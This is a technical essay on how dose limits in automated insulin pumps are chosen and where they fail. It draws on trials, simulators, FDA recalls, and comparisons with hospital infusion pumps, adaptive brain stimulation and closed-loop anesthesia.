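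One of Loop's limits also serves two purposes that don't fit together well. The maximum bolus is the largest single dose the user can give, and twice that amount is the most insulin on board that automatic dosing may build up. If the example patient sets the maximum bolus at 6 units, enough for a 60-gram meal, automatic dosing may build up to 12 units on board, although the patient needs only 2 units at 220 mg/dL. In practice, preventing an overdose depends mostly on the glucose forecast.

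### Learning from the settings people already use

Developers can also base a range on the settings of people whose glucose is well controlled and seldom low. They might take the middle 90% of those settings as the recommended range and place the absolute bounds further out.

Tidepool has pump data that could be used to set limits. Its *Let's Talk About Your Insulin Pump Data* describes 479 years of records from 803 volunteers. Insulin needs rose until about age 18, and the median basal rate for adults was between 0.75 and 0.9 units per hour. Tidepool doesn't present this analysis as the source of its guardrails, but it shows how setting limits from user data can go wrong. Tidepool left out the top and bottom 10% of values to keep the graphs readable. This is harmless in a graph, but a developer who set limits from the trimmed data would leave out the people for whom the limits matter most.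 Many of the donors had also been diagnosed within the last five years, when some people still produce a little insulin. Tidepool's *Our Largest Dataset Yet* adds that its donors may over-represent people with good insurance and steady access to care.

In clearing Tidepool Loop, the FDA relied on a study of 872 people who used the open-source version. According to the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces, only 175 of them counted as intended users, meaning they were aged six or over and had kept their settings within Tidepool's ranges at least 90% of the time. Over six months, their time in range rose from 62% to 70%, while their median time below 70 mg/dL hardly changed, from 1.8% to 1.9%.

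Across all participants, time below 70 mg/dL was 2.7 to 2.8%, higher than among those who kept their settings within the guardrails. This difference is weak evidence that the guardrails help, because it existed before the new users started Loop. Selecting people by the settings they kept could also exclude someone who had a bad low and then moved outside the guardrails.

The 175 intended users had 23 episodes of severe hypoglycemia, a rate of 42 per 100 person-years, down from 192 in the three months before they enrolled. Some of that fall probably wasn't due to Loop, since people who join a study after a bad spell often improve anyway. The FDA judged the study too small to compare rates of serious events. It also noted that participants were mostly white and relatively wealthy, with few adolescents, and said it would order a further study once the product was on sale. The results show that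 people can manage well inside these ranges, but not whether narrower or wider ranges would be safer.

### Worst-case runs on virtual patients

In a simulator, engineers can hold the controller's output at the ceiling while virtual patients sleep, find the patient whose glucose falls furthest, and lower the ceiling until that patient's glucose stays above a chosen level. Then they test this ceiling on days when insulin needs are high. If glucose stays far above target in some patients, no fixed value will work, and the limit has to change with the patient's state.

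Tidepool chose its settings for exercise, though not its guardrails, by running 960,000 simulations on ten virtual patients, some with therapy settings that were wrong by up to 25%. Including wrong settings is a good idea because people most need a limit when their pump is programmed incorrectly.

The best-known simulator comes from the universities of Virginia and Padova. In 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of closed-loop control, as *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* recounts. A team with good simulation results could then go straight to a trial in people. The FDA's decision did not let simulations replace that trial or approve a way of choosing dose limits. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good results in the simulator don't guarantee good results in people, and recommends using the simulator to test extreme situations and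 rule out poor designs.

The full simulator has 300 virtual people with type 1 diabetes: 100 children, 100 adolescents and 100 adults. If a ceiling is safe for all of them, it could still harm up to 1% of real patients (at 95% confidence), even if the virtual people were a random sample of real patients. The commercial version described in *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* has only 33, which raises the figure to 9%. With ten virtual patients, as in Tidepool's search and many studies of learned controllers, it is about 26%.

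The virtual patients are also steadier than real ones. In the 2008 and 2013 versions, insulin sensitivity didn't change over the day, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that a 2017 version added these daily changes, including the dawn phenomenon, an early-morning rise in glucose. A limit tested on the older versions could look safer than it is when a patient is most sensitive to insulin, and less restrictive than it is at dawn.

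Other changes in insulin need are harder to simulate. The simulator used in *Dynamic Insulin Basal Needs Estimation and Parameters Adjustment in Type 1 Diabetes* couldn't represent illness, exercise or high-fat meals, so the researchers halved the insulin that reached the virtual patient to imitate a sudden rise in need. This is a reasonable way to test whether a ceiling is too low, but it doesn't test the effect of exercise, which lowers the need for insulin and makes a high ceiling more dangerous.

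Even a very large number of simulations doesn't make up for these gaps. DEKA Research and Development, which moved Tidepool's algorithm from the phone into its own pump, simulated about a million random days. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the original and the new version performed equivalently in 99.76% of them, and rounding differences explained the rest. DEKA ran the simulations to show that it had copied the algorithm faithfully, so if the original had a badly chosen limit, a copy with the same limit would still have passed.

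### Why clinical trials seldom settle the number

Investigators could compare two ceilings by giving each to a different group using the same controller, but the trial would have to be large because severe hypoglycemia, the harm that matters most, is rare. Among the Loop users who had no severe hypoglycemia in the three months before enrolling, the rate during the study was about 22 episodes per 100 person-years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase, to 33, a trial would need roughly 360 person-years in each group. The 175 intended users contributed about 54 person-years in total.

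Regulators don't necessarily ask for such a trial. When Tandem added a maximum basal rate that users can set, it supplied bench tests and a human-factors study but no clinical data, according to Innolitics' *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology*. This seems reasonable for a feature that can only lower the pump's existing limit, but it also means nobody tested which value users should choose.

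Records from ordinary use are much larger. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Correction Factor* analyzes 22,000 users of Control-IQ+. Users whose correction factor was below 1580 divided by their total daily insulin dose, about 7% stronger than the usual 1700, spent more time in range and no more time below 70 mg/dL. Stronger basal rates and carbohydrate ratios were also associated with more time in range, but with slightly more lows. The analysis comes from the manufacturer and covers adjustable settings rather than fixed limits. Clinicians may also have chosen stronger settings for people who were already doing well. Still, it suggests that cautious settings reduce time in range and that many users could safely take somewhat more insulin.

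### Carbohydrates nobody ate

There is little direct evidence on how much a tight ceiling worsens glucose control. In the GlucOS simulations, the limiter reduced time in range by an average of 1.6 percentage points when the network was working correctly. In real life, people look for a way around the limit rather than accept such a loss.

Core Human Factors describes Loop users who set the maximum basal rate very high so that the system would cover their meals without a bolus. After a wrong carbohydrate count or a lost connection, they received too much insulin and reported low glucose.

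Others enter carbohydrates they haven't eaten into the software. *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, an interview study of women who use open-source systems, calls these entries "fake carbs". One woman tried changing her whole profile when her insulin needs rose, but it didn't work. She now raises her basal rate and, if that isn't enough, adds some false carbohydrates, after which the system "reacts a little more aggressively".

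Interviews can't show how common it is for users to overstate their carbohydrates to get more insulin, and the best available figures are ambiguous. In *Does minimed 780GTM insulin pump system affect energy and nutrient intake?*, users entered an average of 221 grams of carbohydrate a day into their pumps after three months of automatic mode, but recorded only 185 in their food diaries. After six months, the averages were 230 and 184 grams. For the example patient, that 46-gram difference would add 4.6 units of insulin a day. Some users may have padded their entries, but people also forget to write down food, so the pump's figure could be the more accurate one.

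False carbohydrate entries defeat the limits because the software raises the insulin dose to cover any carbohydrate entered. Suppose the example patient is at 220 mg/dL, with no insulin still active from earlier doses, and enters 20 grams of carbohydrate without eating any. The software expects the food to raise glucose by 100 mg/dL and offers 4 units instead of 2. Four units is the right dose if the patient happens to need twice the usual insulin that day, but otherwise it will push glucose toward 20 mg/dL.

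The protections that should catch this mistake rely on the same forecast. While the software expects glucose to rise from food that was never eaten, it can forecast 120 mg/dL when glucose is actually heading to 20, so it does not suspend delivery. An insulin-on-board limit that relaxes after a meal also relaxes after this false one. Only limits that don't depend on food, such as the maximum bolus and the maximum basal rate, work as before. An adaptive controller may also adapt incorrectly, because its records now include meals that needed insulin but never raised glucose.

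The controller can offset some of the excess insulin by delivering less later. In the randomized trial *Impact of erroneous meal insulin bolus with dual-hormone artificial pancreas*, overstating a 45-gram meal raised the median bolus from 4.8 units to 8.4. The system then delivered 4.3 units of basal insulin instead of 5.7, a difference that could be due to chance. At most, this offset 1.4 of the 3.6 extra units. The participants had also eaten a real meal, and their system could give glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Someone who enters carbohydrates they haven't eaten into an ordinary pump has neither protection.

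Tightening a limit may not reduce the insulin users receive, because they may enter false information to get the same amount. It would be safer to let them request more insulin openly, for example through a temporary setting for illness or part of the menstrual cycle that raises the limit by a known amount and then expires.

### Wider ranges for type 2 diabetes

The range a device must cover has grown as manufacturers have extended their systems to type 2 diabetes. By May 2025, Control-IQ+ covered both types, as Innolitics records, and took the user's weight and daily insulin as inputs. Twiist now covers both types too. At the recommended limit of five times the basal rate, the ceiling would be 21 units per hour for a twiist user with a basal rate of 4.2 units per hour, and 1 unit per hour for the child with a rate of 0.2.

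Older defaults don't suit the new users. Medtronic's *Initiation settings* (2025) gives a default maximum basal rate of 2 units per hour and a default maximum bolus of 10 units. An adult who needs 4.2 units per hour can't program even the background rate until someone raises the default. (Medtronic says that only the carbohydrate ratio and the active insulin time affect its SmartGuard automation, so the default probably matters only in manual mode.)

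The 6-unit cap on Control-IQ's automatic boluses now also affects patients very differently. It hardly ever affects the example patient. For an adult with a correction factor of 9 mg/dL per unit, it reduces every automatic correction once forecast glucose passes 200 mg/dL, and the 6 units it allows lower glucose by only 54 mg/dL. For the child with a factor of 170, the same 6 units could in principle lower glucose by about 1,000 mg/dL. Raising the cap would help the adult but make it even less useful for the child. Tying it to the daily insulin total would suit both, but entering that total as 100 units instead of 10 would set the cap far too high. A system built only for people with modest insulin needs could reject that entry as a mistake, but one that serves adults on 200 units a day has to accept it.

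## Harm that the limits do not prevent

However carefully someone chooses a limit, it restricts only the dose that the software orders. If the limiter's code is correct, every command passes through it and the processor runs it on time, then at every step

lowest permitted dose ≤ commanded dose ≤ highest permitted dose.

A state-dependent limit sets the maximum dose using the software's own records of glucose, past doses and settings. It therefore guarantees only that the dose does not exceed the maximum calculated from those records, even if they are wrong.

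Nothing follows about the patient's glucose without further assumptions. The reading has to match the true glucose level, the pump has to deliver what the software orders, and the settings have to fit the patient, whose response to insulin can change from one day to the next. With no insulin on board, no food and a correct basal rate, glucose settles at

true glucose − true correction factor × extra insulin delivered.

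The insulin-on-board limit depends only on the sensor reading, the programmed correction factor and the dose ordered. For the example patient at a reading of 220 mg/dL, the limit permits 2 units above basal. Errors in the other values change the result as follows.

| What is wrong | Where glucose settles (mg/dL) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 |
| The reading is 20 mg/dL too high | 100 |
| One unit lowers glucose by 60 mg/dL instead of 50 | 100 |
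| The pump delivers 10% too much | 110 |
| All three | 68 |

Together, the errors cause hypoglycemia even though the limiter works correctly. Each error alone would leave the patient safe, and the first two are no larger than ordinary daily variation.

### A wrong glucose value

Suppose the sensor reads 220 mg/dL when the patient's glucose is actually 120. The insulin-on-board limit again allows 2 units above basal, which lower true glucose to 20. A fixed ceiling of four times basal only spreads the 2 units over 40 minutes.

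The correction factor cancels out of this calculation. If the controller gives everything the limit permits, glucose settles at

target − (reading − true glucose),

so a reading 100 mg/dL too high leaves any patient 100 mg/dL below target, whether they need 10 units a day or 200. Scaling the limit to the person doesn't help. With a target of 120, an error of more than 50 mg/dL leads to hypoglycemia, and with a target of 100, an error of more than 30 is enough. A typical 10% error at 120 mg/dL is harmless, since it moves the result by only 12.

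If the sensor stays 100 mg/dL too high, it also hides the low glucose that it caused. When the patient's glucose reaches 20, the display shows 120, which is the target. Low-glucose suspension and the low-glucose alarm are both triggered by a reading of about 70, which this sensor would never show. GlucOS's check on observed glucose would also miss the error, because it compares changes in glucose, which a constant error does not affect. A sensor stuck at 220 is even worse, and led to the 4.6 extra units in the earlier example.

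Readings that are too low cause the opposite problem. In November 2025 Abbott told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors, which could read below the true glucose level for long periods. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault as of January 7, 2026. FDA says the false readings can lead people to make harmful decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin, and does not name automated pumps as a cause.

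An automated pump could still make the same mistake without any human decision. If the example patient's glucose is 220 and the sensor reads 120, the limit permits only basal insulin. Even if a learned controller detected that the sensor was reading low, it couldn't give a correction dose, because the limiter relies on the same sensor. If the sensor read below 70, the pump would stop insulin altogether.

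The controller can also have a wrong glucose value when the sensor is accurate. In February 2025, Tandem began recalling version 7.9 of its pump software, which misjudged glucose trends across gaps in the sensor data. According to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), the error occurred when glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap, and could lead to too much or too little insulin. For example, if glucose was 260 mg/dL before a 20-minute gap and 200 after it, it was falling by 3 mg/dL per minute. Software that treated it as steady could add insulin while glucose was already falling, and a limit that used the same trend would allow it.

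Tandem phoned the affected customers and told them to turn off Control-IQ+ immediately. The FDA put the recall in Class I, the most serious of its three classes, though the record for the Mobi covers only 85 pumps.

A much larger recall followed in August 2025 because some t:slim X2 and Mobi pumps could give an unexpected automatic correction bolus when paired with a Dexcom G7 sensor. RegDataLab (2025), which republishes the recall record, lists 122,958 pumps and attributes the problem to a defect in the pump software, not the sensor. The recall was Class II, the middle class. The record doesn't give the size of the boluses, so Control-IQ's cap of 6 units per automatic bolus may have held throughout. But the example patient seldom needs more than 2 units for a correction, so an unneeded bolus well below the cap could cause an emergency.

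Losing the sensor reading is also dangerous, because a limit that depends on glucose cannot adjust without it. The iLet, used with the same Dexcom sensor, had a software fault that could cause this. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026) reports that a reading could arrive late, after which the pump switched to dosing without the sensor. Unless the user entered blood glucose values by hand, the pump then gave only basal insulin and requested meal doses, and did not correct high glucose or reduce insulin when glucose was low. The recall covered 1,080 pumps.

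### The pump delivers a different amount

In February 2026 Medtronic warned that every model in three series of its MiniMed pumps could deliver too much insulin when held above the place where the insulin enters the body, and too little when held below it. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MiniMed 770G System* (2026) gives device design as the cause and counts 95,704 pumps of that model. RegDataLab (2026) lists another 453,144 of the newer 780G.

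When the pump is above the infusion site, the weight of the insulin in the tube adds pressure that pushes insulin toward the body. Under the new instructions, users should not wear the pump more than 14 inches (35.5 cm) above the site. At that height the added pressure is about 3.5 kilopascals, or 3 to 4% of normal air pressure.

The limiter can't correct for the extra insulin because the software has no data on it. Medtronic's *Pump Placement with Respect to Infusion Site Notification* (2026) explains that neither the pump's history nor its reports record the difference. An insulin-on-board estimate based on that history would therefore be too low, and the next dose could be too large.

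Medtronic doesn't say how much extra insulin a raised pump can deliver, but it warns that people who need little insulin or are very sensitive to it may notice a change in their glucose. An extra half unit would lower glucose by 25 mg/dL in the example patient and by 85 mg/dL in the small child from the earlier examples, who has a correction factor of 170. Young children are also the most likely to have a parent hold the pump above them while operating it.

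By January 27, 2026, Medtronic had found no complaints that it could attribute to the problem. This is mildly reassuring, but a user with unexplained low blood glucose has little reason to suspect the pump's height when the pump keeps no record of the error.

Air pressure can cause a similar error. Medtronic's *Pump Delivery Volume Accuracy (DVA) during Changes in Air Pressure* (2025) warns that when pressure drops, as it does after takeoff, tiny air bubbles in the reservoir may expand and push out insulin. This can happen even when the user has suspended delivery or set the rate to zero, so a dose limit of zero does not prevent it.

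Cabin pressure in flight is about three-quarters of the pressure at sea level, so a bubble grows by about a third. A bubble 4 mm across has a volume of about 0.03 milliliters and would push out roughly 0.01 milliliters of insulin, or 1 unit at the standard concentration. If all of it reached the example patient, it would lower glucose from 120 mg/dL to 70. Between 2003 and 2024, Medtronic received 138 complaints that might relate to the problem, including 19 reports of serious injury, but it confirmed none of them.

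A pump also moves insulin for reasons other than dosing. In January 2026 Tandem recalled a Czech user guide that told people to check that the infusion set was connected to the body instead of disconnected. FDA says following this instruction could cause unintended insulin delivery. The instruction was presumably part of the steps for filling a new tube, when the pump pushes insulin through until the air is out. Dose limits may not apply to that insulin because it isn't meant for the body.

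### Settings and entries

A limiter can check whether an entry is within a range, but not whether it is what the person meant to type. In May 2025 Insulet warned users of the Omnipod 5 iPhone app about a fault on phones set to a region that uses decimal commas. The app ignored the comma, so it could treat 0.1 units as 1 unit, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025). About 80,000 people used the app, but only those who had changed their phone's settings were at risk.

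A maximum bolus blocks only the larger errors of this kind. If the example patient's maximum is 6 units, the pump would still deliver a dose that an error had raised from 0.5 units to 5. The extra 4.5 units could in principle lower glucose by 225 mg/dL. The maximum has to allow 5 units because the patient sometimes needs that much for a meal.

Insulet corrected the app again that September. If a user held a finger on an entry field to magnify it and tapped a digit at the same time, the app entered the digit twice. The FDA warns that this could lead to too much insulin and gives the bolus entry and the insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio as examples. A bolus of 1 unit could become 11, which a 6-unit maximum would catch.

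An error in the carbohydrate ratio can also make a dose too small, which an upper limit cannot prevent. A person who needs one unit of insulin for every 8 grams of carbohydrate but enters 88 would receive 0.7 units for a 60-gram meal instead of 7.5.

Sometimes the wrong person makes the entry. The iLet's limited access mode locks the screen behind a passcode, but in some software versions a person could get past the lock by pressing icons in the status bar. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump, iLet Dosing Decision Software* (2026) warns that someone could then announce a meal or stop insulin delivery without authorization. A child playing with the pump could trigger a bolus sized for a real meal, and the dose limit would offer little protection because it has to allow meal boluses.

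### Too little insulin

Every dose range in the earlier sections includes zero, because someone whose glucose is low and falling may need the pump to stop. The limiter therefore accepts a proposed dose of zero at every step, even if the controller proposes it all night. Raising the minimum dose would force insulin on people with low glucose, and it would not help a patient whose pump had stopped or whose tube had come loose.

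When the example patient's basal insulin stops, glucose rises slowly at first, but after four hours it is nearly 120 mg/dL higher than it would have been. After eight hours the same calculation gives a rise of more than 300 mg/dL. The real rise would probably be smaller, because the kidneys remove some of the excess, but by then the main danger is ketoacidosis. Without insulin the body burns fat for fuel, and the acids this produces build up in the blood.

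The largest injury count in these recalls comes from pumps that stopped delivering insulin when they should have continued. Pumps normally check for an occlusion, a blockage that keeps insulin from flowing, but some Tandem Mobi pumps raised the alarm when nothing was blocked. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that the pump then suspended delivery until the user acknowledged the alarm and resumed treatment. In its notice of November 25, 2026, the FDA put the recall in its most serious class. *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump Recall* (Ticong, 2026) reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths as of October 28.

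A blockage alarm is a risk control measure, so these injuries came from a safety feature and not from a dosing decision. A detector that isn't sensitive enough can leave the patient without insulin or a warning, while one that is too sensitive stops insulin that was flowing normally. A patient who is awake can restart the pump within a minute, but one who sleeps through the alarm may get no insulin until morning.

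Two other Tandem faults involved the parts that warn the user. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* concerns t:slim X2 pumps in which faulty speaker wiring could cause a malfunction that stopped insulin delivery. In the other case, according to FDA, the Mobi's software monitors the electric current of the vibration motor used for alerts, and could wrongly detect a fault in that motor. The agency told affected users to silence the alarm and switch to their backup method of insulin delivery. There is a case for stopping a pump that can't warn its user, but then every false detection also stops insulin delivery.

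The 2026 Omnipod recall happened because some Pods had a small tear in the tubing just above the skin, so insulin could leak out instead of entering the body. The software was not at fault. According to FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall*, Insulet had reported 24 serious injuries and no deaths by May 20. FDA says the leak might trigger an Automated Delivery Restriction alert or no alert at all, and tells users not to rely on alerts alone.

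As with a blocked tube, the insulin-on-board limit can make the problem worse. Suppose the example patient's glucose is 320 mg/dL and half of a 4-unit correction leaks away. The patient still needs 2 units, but the limit at first permits nothing above basal. As the estimate of insulin on board falls, the limit allows another correction, and half of that leaks too.

### When the body changes

Exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin, during the activity and for hours afterwards. A dose that was right when the pump delivered it can therefore cause low blood sugar during a run an hour later.

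The hours after exercise are a particular problem for limits based on basal insulin. If the example patient needs only 0.7 units per hour on the night after a hard workout, a basal rate of 1 unit per hour delivers 2.4 unneeded units over eight hours. That could lower glucose by about 120 mg/dL, or more if the correction factor has also risen. The insulin-on-board limit would not prevent this, because it always permits the basal dose and doesn't count it as extra. The patient depends on the controller or the low-glucose suspension to cut delivery below basal as the readings fall.

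Illness usually raises insulin needs. In the earlier example, they tripled for a day, and an insulin-on-board limit left glucose near 290 mg/dL. A stomach illness can instead lower them. If the example patient takes 6 units for a 60-gram meal and then vomits most of the food, the insulin stays in the body and could in principle lower glucose by 300 mg/dL. The bolus was correct when the patient took it, and limits applied afterward cannot remove the insulin.

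### How much the other protections catch

Designers and prescribers of these systems can fairly reply that no patient depends on a single limit. A controller that gives slightly too much insulin detects the fall in glucose and gives less at the next step. If it doesn't react in time, low-glucose suspension stops insulin delivery, an alarm sounds, and the patient can eat sugar.

A second restriction can reduce the harm. Control-IQ+ delivers only 60% of a calculated correction (Tandem Diabetes Care, *How to Make Control IQ Adjustments*, 2026). If it forecasts 220 mg/dL from a reading that is 100 mg/dL too high, it gives the example patient an automatic bolus of 1.3 units, and true glucose falls from 120 to about 54 instead of 20. The display would then show about 154, below the 180 that triggers another automatic bolus. A glucose of 54 still needs treatment, but a person who is awake can usually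 treat it.

When a Pod leaks or a raised pump delivers too much insulin, the sensor still gives correct readings, so the controller and the glucose alarms can respond. When the sensor reads too high, the controller, the insulin-on-board limit, the suspension and the alarm can all fail together because they share its readings. The only independent checks are then the patient's symptoms and a finger-prick test, neither of which works while the patient is asleep. FDA told users of the recalled Abbott sensors to use a blood glucose meter whenever readings didn't match how they felt.

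Trials give some idea of how often serious harm occurs despite the limits. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) reports on 112 people who used Control-IQ for six months. None had severe hypoglycemia, usually defined as low blood sugar that the person can't treat without help, and one had ketoacidosis. With 56 person-years of use, the absence of severe hypoglycemia rules out only a rate above about 5 per 100 person-years.

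The iLet trial had less favorable results. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Bionic Pancreas Research Group, 2022) reported 17.7 severe lows per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 with standard care. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The trial lasted only 13 weeks, so the iLet's rate is based on about ten events. Nobody in either group had ketoacidosis. The intended users in the Loop study had a much higher rate of severe lows, 42 per 100 person-years, but their rate was even higher before they joined.

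*Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis in young people* (Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues, 2025) gives firmer numbers because it followed far more people. This registry study compared automated delivery with ordinary pumps and sensors in 13,922 people aged 2 to 20, mostly in Germany.

| Events per 100 person-years | Automated delivery | Ordinary pump and sensor |
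|---|---|---|
| Severe hypoglycemia | 5.59 | 6.63 |
| Ketoacidosis | 1.74 | 0.96 |

Chance could explain the difference in severe hypoglycemia, but not the difference in ketoacidosis. Among 100,000 young people, these rates would mean about 800 more cases of ketoacidosis a year with automated delivery, and perhaps 1,000 fewer cases of severe hypoglycemia.

The reply is partly right. These systems seem to cause no more severe hypoglycemia than the treatment they replace, even though their software changes the dose day and night, and users of automated systems generally spend more time with their glucose in range. But the rates include episodes from every cause, so they can't show how many overdoses the limits stopped. The remaining risk, more than five severe episodes per 100 person-years, is still substantial.

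The higher rate of ketoacidosis is harder to explain. Families choose their treatment, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't fully adjust for. With automation, people may also take longer to notice a failing tube, because the controller can mask the problem by increasing the insulin dose. With an ordinary pump, glucose would rise earlier, and someone might change the tube sooner.

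## The same design in other medical devices

Insulin is hard to limit because a dose keeps acting for hours after delivery and stopping delivery is safe only for a while. Other treatments differ on both points. A simple fixed limit protects patients much better in some of them than it does in an insulin pump, but in others no fixed value is safe enough to rely on.

### Drug libraries in hospital infusion pumps

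A hospital infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a rate that a nurse programs. Most hospitals now use "smart" pumps, which store a list of drugs, called a drug library, with dose limits that the hospital chooses. The pump uses fixed rules to compare the programmed dose with these limits. A person proposes the dose, and no part of the system learns.

A dose beyond a soft limit triggers a warning, which the nurse can override. The pump refuses to run a dose beyond a hard limit, so the nurse must change the dose or stop using the drug library. In *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026), Souza, Mourad and colleagues, who all work for the pump manufacturer Baxter, analyzed 13.7 million infusions given at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020.

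| Alert | Alerts per 100 infusions | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% |
| Large change from the current rate | 20.3 | 97.8% |
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Override not possible |

Many of the overrides were probably correct, since doctors and nurses often raise a dose on purpose. But a nurse who dismisses 13 of every 14 soft-limit warnings may well dismiss a warning about a real dosing error.

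About 3% of infusions had a "good catch", the researchers' term for an alert after which staff changed the program. Hard limits produced 68% of these catches but less than 10% of the alerts. This comparison makes hard limits look slightly better than they are, because the researchers counted every hard-limit alert as a catch, apparently even if the nurse then gave the same dose outside the drug library. The records also can't show how many of the original doses would have caused harm.

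Staff ran 542,051 infusions, or 3.9%, in basic mode, where the drug library's limits don't apply. In one set of records, the share was more than a quarter. A hard limit works only while the nurse uses the library, much as an insulin limit works only while the user enters carbohydrates they actually eat.

*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* gives a better idea of the errors that hard limits stop. Between 2014 and 2016, staff caring for newborns tried 160 times to exceed a hard maximum, once by a factor of 29, and canceled the infusion each time. The researchers reviewed 20 of the attempts and found that 15 were real discrepancies, while the other five may have been attempts to fill the tubing quickly. Soft maximums produced 10,168 alerts. Staff overrode 79% of them and canceled or changed the infusion after the other 2,093, so the soft limits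 may have prevented more errors in total, though probably smaller ones.

Hospitals can test a limit against the mistakes it is meant to catch. In *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, researchers studied reported errors in a neonatal unit, then programmed pumps at 2, 5 and 10 times the intended rate for two imaginary babies weighing 1 and 3.5 kg. Insulin pump developers could test a maximum bolus in the same way.

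Which fallback is safe depends on the drug. Most patients can miss ten minutes of an antibiotic without harm, but stopping a drug that supports blood pressure can be dangerous within minutes. The pump is therefore designed to leave the decision to the nurse, who is usually close enough to make it.

### Adaptive deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, implanted electrodes deliver electrical pulses that ease stiffness, slowness and tremor. The usual form keeps the strength, or amplitude, of the pulses constant. The adaptive form changes the amplitude in response to a brain rhythm of between 8 and 30 cycles per second, which the same electrodes record and which tends to be stronger when symptoms are worse.

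*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes how a clinician sets the amplitude limits for each patient. The upper limit is the highest safe amplitude that controls symptoms with few side effects while the patient is off medication. The lower limit is the lowest amplitude that still controls symptoms once the patient has taken medication.

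The controller follows fixed rules and does not learn. In dual-threshold mode, it raises the amplitude while the brain signal is above an upper threshold, lowers it while the signal is below a lower threshold, and otherwise holds it steady. By default, the amplitude takes 2.5 minutes to ramp up and 5 minutes to ramp down. In single-threshold mode, it moves between the two amplitude limits in a quarter of a second.

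In earlier studies the amplitude could fall to zero, and in at least one of them symptoms sometimes returned, so the lower limit is now above zero. An insulin pump can't have such a minimum.

The upper limit on stimulation also protects the patient better than a limit on insulin does. If a fault makes the brain signal look permanently high, the device stays at an amplitude that the clinician has already tried on this patient, and the stimulation doesn't build up in the body. An insulin limit can't be tested this way, because nobody could safely give a sleeping person with diabetes four times the basal rate for a whole night. However, the clinician finds the upper stimulation limit while the patient is off medication. Medication and strong stimulation together can cause involuntary movements, called dyskinesia, at an amplitude that was comfortable before.

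Movement and heartbeats can also distort the recorded signal. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, a study of eight patients, lists wrong adjustments caused by these distortions as one of the difficulties, although six of the eight chose to stay on the adaptive mode. The fallback is unusually good because patients in the main trial could pause the adaptive mode at any time and return to their previous constant settings.

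That trial, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 68 people who were already doing well on constant stimulation. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports results for 40 people in dual-threshold mode and 35 in single-threshold mode, many of whom tried both. The trial aimed for at least half of them to keep roughly as many hours of good symptom control, without troublesome dyskinesia, as they had on constant stimulation. This was achieved by 91% in dual-threshold mode and 79% in single-threshold mode. The investigators counted a loss of less than two hours a day as success, a cutoff they chose after the fact. All but one of the side effects of stimulation resolved while clinicians were still adjusting the settings, and no serious device-related adverse events occurred during about ten months of follow-up.

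The trial evaluated each mode only in people who tolerated it, so the percentages apply to patients for whom a clinician had already found workable limits. Medtronic (2025) announced FDA approval of its adaptive system, BrainSense, on February 24, 2025. Healio's *FDA approves first adaptive deep brain stimulation system for Parkinson's disease* (2025) reports that the company said the approval was based on ADAPT-PD.

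### Verified limits for propofol

Propofol keeps a patient unconscious during surgery. A closed-loop system adjusts the infusion rate using a monitor that estimates the depth of anesthesia from brain activity. The patient may wake if the dose is too low, and too high a dose can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure.

van Heusden, West and colleagues, in *Safety, constraints and anti-windup in closed-loop anesthesia*, proposed limits that keep the drug's concentration within its therapeutic range. No routine monitor measures that concentration during surgery, so the software predicts it from a model of an average patient, much as a pump estimates insulin on board. An unusual patient may need more or less than the range allows. The infusion then stays at the bound, which tells the anesthesiologist that the patient is responding abnormally and leaves the next step to a person.

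Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues (2017), in *A Formally-Verified Safety System for Closed-Loop Anesthesia*, restated this safety system in mathematical form so that they could verify it. *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (2018), by the same group, extends the approach to blood pressure. As in the Simplex architecture, a safe controller must step in before recovery becomes impossible. For a given patient model, the software calculates the viability kernel, which is the set of all states from which some permitted infusion rate can still keep blood pressure within bounds.

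Nobody knows a new patient's exact response in advance, so the researchers used models of ten at-risk patients, calculated the set for each, and kept only the states that belong to all ten sets. As long as the patient stays in this common set, a safe infusion rate exists whichever of the ten models is right.

The drawback is that everyone's limit is based on the most sensitive of the ten patients. To loosen the limit, the software compares each model's prediction with the measured fall in blood pressure, discards any model that is wrong by more than 17 percentage points, and recalculates the safe set from the models that remain. The first few minutes of data were enough to rule out the outliers.

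The guarantee holds only if the real patient responds like one of the ten, which the researchers admit may be unrealistic. The proof does not cover patients who react more strongly than all ten, even though they need the limit most.

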